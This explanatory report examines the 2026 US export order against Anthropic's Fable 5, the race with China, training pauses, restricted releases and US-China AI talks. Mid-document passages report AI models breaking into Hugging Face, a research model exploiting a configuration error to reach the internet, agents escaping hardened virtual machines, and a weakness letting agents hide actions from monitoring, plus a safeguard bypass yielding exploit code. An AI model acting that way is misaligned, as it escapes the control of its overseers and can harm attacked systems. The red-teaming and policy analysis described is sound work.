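The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received the order at 5:21 pm and had to comply at once. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

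Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in his letter to Amodei that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence because of the risk of military-intelligence use.

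Neither power fit the order well. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the choice of the second odd, because that rule concerns a defined set of foreign users, whereas the order covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown adds that the department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

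The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using their technique, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special capability, because every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could already get from a domestic model what the reported technique drew out of Fable 5, so blocking Fable 5 did not deny it that capability.

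Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and its tests covered only what Amazon had reported. Officials could reasonably have worried that a better bypass would unlock the rest of the model's hacking ability. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", and would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

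In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the evidence. They addressed the order's main weakness by asking whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether his department had judged all of them by the same standard. They also raised the effect on American competitiveness.

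Politics could be part of the explanation, since the government had already blacklisted Anthropic over military use. A person close to the company told reporters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. But the department withdrew the order quickly and on terms Anthropic could meet, which would be surprising if it had aimed to punish the company.

Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick also cited an updated evaluation of the risk that foreign services would obtain the models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless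 requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed a scale from 0 to 4. According to Riegler and colleagues, a bypass scores zero if someone could get an equivalent result from a publicly available tool in a reasonable time without extra expert help. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would probably have scored zero. Anthropic helped design the scale and has a stake in the result, but others could use the scale to check the claim.

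The order restricted access to a frontier model for 18 days, but it did not stop Anthropic from training a new one. It could have slowed research slightly, because the company's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 until 26 June. It also took the model away from people who were using it to fix software. Baran reports that more than 100 security researchers objected to the order for this reason.

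The episode complicates the race argument, because fear of China led Washington to switch off an American company's best product. Other developers noticed, and on 26 June another company said it was releasing its new models first to a small group whose members it had named to the government, at the government's request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignore the voluntary process. Rivalry with China can therefore be a reason to restrict access to models without restricting training.

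### Whether the pace needs China

American companies might race just as hard if China had no AI industry. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, while Chinese models took months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a leaked 2023 Google memo arguing that AI developers had "no moat", meaning nothing stopped one from overtaking another. They think this means the companies will have to keep competing to be seen as the leader.

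Timing supports this objection. A developer four months ahead of Chinese models could pause for one month and still lead them, but in that month it could lose many customers to an American competitor only weeks behind. For a single company, domestic rivals are therefore the stronger reason not to pause.

Defenders of the race argument can reply that China affects governments more than companies. A government can restrain all its own companies at once, so that none loses ground to another, but it can't restrain foreign ones, which gives officials a reason not to act. On this view, American companies move fast because they compete with each other, and fear of China keeps the government from slowing them down. This is plausible, and it fits the voluntary design of the June order. But it holds only if the United States would otherwise have regulated, and Americans have other reasons for opposing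 regulation, such as economic growth and a general dislike of federal rules.

Commercial demand would remain too. Anthropic has grown largely by selling help with programming, and its customers would want that whether or not China had good models. If hacking skill rises largely as a by-product of coding skill, this demand alone could sustain much of the growth. But it might not support spending at the current rate. Investors are paying for capacity well ahead of revenue, and some may expect support from governments that regard the industry as strategic. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much investment depends on that expectation.

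Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the race. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to override burdensome state laws on AI and to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted material. It supported both requests by arguing that restrictions on American companies would help China. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that warnings of cyber danger can help a company too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use, so a reputation for danger can also advertise a model's performance.

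The companies' arguments may be right even though the companies have a stake in them. The arguments also match what officials already believed, so it is hard to say how much difference the lobbying makes. Anthropic has not always favoured speed. When it protested against the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

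China's shortage of chips might also mean that it doesn't put much pressure on the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, argues that although the United States is ahead, China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief is enough to sustain a race. The measured lag of four to seven months makes it reasonable, at least for short hacking tasks. It is less reasonable for long operations, where GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of the best open-weight model.

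The evidence suggests that American companies and their customers do most to keep the pace up. Competition with China probably adds to it, mainly by making governments reluctant to limit training. Several developers slowed down in 2026, which needs explaining if, as the strongest version of the race argument holds, nobody can risk slowing down.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI has twice paused some of its model training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Anthropic said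 in August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

These pauses affected training as well as access, but were too short to change the trend much. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a pause that delays everything by a full month makes the horizon on any later date 14% shorter than it would have been, which is far smaller than the error in most measurements. The real effect could be smaller still, because researchers can use a pause to plan experiments or improve their code.

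OpenAI used part of the second pause to improve its containment. Its post *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes environments without internet access and teams of AI agents that tried to break out of them. The agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. They also discovered that a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

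OpenAI stopped training its best models while it used strong models to attack its own defences. These attacks made later training safer and gave OpenAI more evidence of what the models could do. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

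GPT-6.2 Astra still solved AISI's Zero Energy range much faster than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's pauses did not stop its models from improving. Neither company waited for China to pause as well. The incidents had shown that training was unsafe, and fixing the problem took weeks. This shows that companies will accept a short delay for a specific reason, but it is weak evidence about whether they would accept a long one out of general caution.

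### Restricted releases

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, with no plan for a general release. Nine weeks later, it released the more capable Fable 5 to the public. In September, OpenAI similarly reserved the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers and trained the public version to refuse advanced cyber requests.

This delayed attackers' access to the strongest models without safeguards, but it did not slow the growth of capability, since both companies went on to build stronger models. Judging by GLM-5.3's results in Anthropic's exploit test, the restriction gave defenders a little over four months before an open-weight model caught up, and Anthropic's partners used that time to find thousands of serious flaws. The restriction probably gave defenders more time against longer attacks, where open-weight models trail further.

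Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker can get more out of a weaker model by improving the software around it, called a scaffold. They cite AgentFlow, a system that searches for better scaffolds and used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, two of which were critical. The search ran on 192 specialised processors for a week, which a well-funded group could afford but a casual criminal probably could not.

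### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

Amodei proposed a more general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

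The step that both companies accepted, an evaluator inside the company, doesn't slow development by itself. The evaluator can find problems that lead to a pause, but the company still decides whether to stop. Coordinating on pace would slow development directly, but it is the hardest step to take without government help because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If Meta declines to take part, other American developers that slow down risk falling behind it, just as governments that slow development risk falling behind China.

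Amodei's change of emphasis is relevant to the race argument. In January 2025, he wanted chip controls to secure an American lead. That goal is consistent with his later position if a lead gives the leader time to be careful. On that view, slowing China down makes it less risky for the US to slow down too. But a company could cite the same lead as a reason to keep going and extend it.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what the White House calls super intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it doesn't limit training or release, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Better internal controls could still lead companies to catch incidents earlier and so pause more often.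 OpenAI paused twice without an accord.

### The talks with China

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the summit later that month, they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both official texts.

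According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the channel for AI incidents and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

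Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents from an American test broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could explain what had happened. But the channel would not slow the development of such agents.

In November, before a further meeting with Chinese officials in Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States had begun the dialogue and the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Of everything the two sides have discussed publicly, this exchange comes closest to what a mutual slowdown would need, because governments that intended to limit dangerous models would have to agree on how to recognise one. Woodward and Rogoyski say the two countries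 together have about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, so an agreement between them could cover nearly all frontier training.

The US and China are still far from such an agreement. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows. Neither government has publicly offered to limit training if the other does. That offer would show whether distrust or the wish to win is the bigger obstacle.
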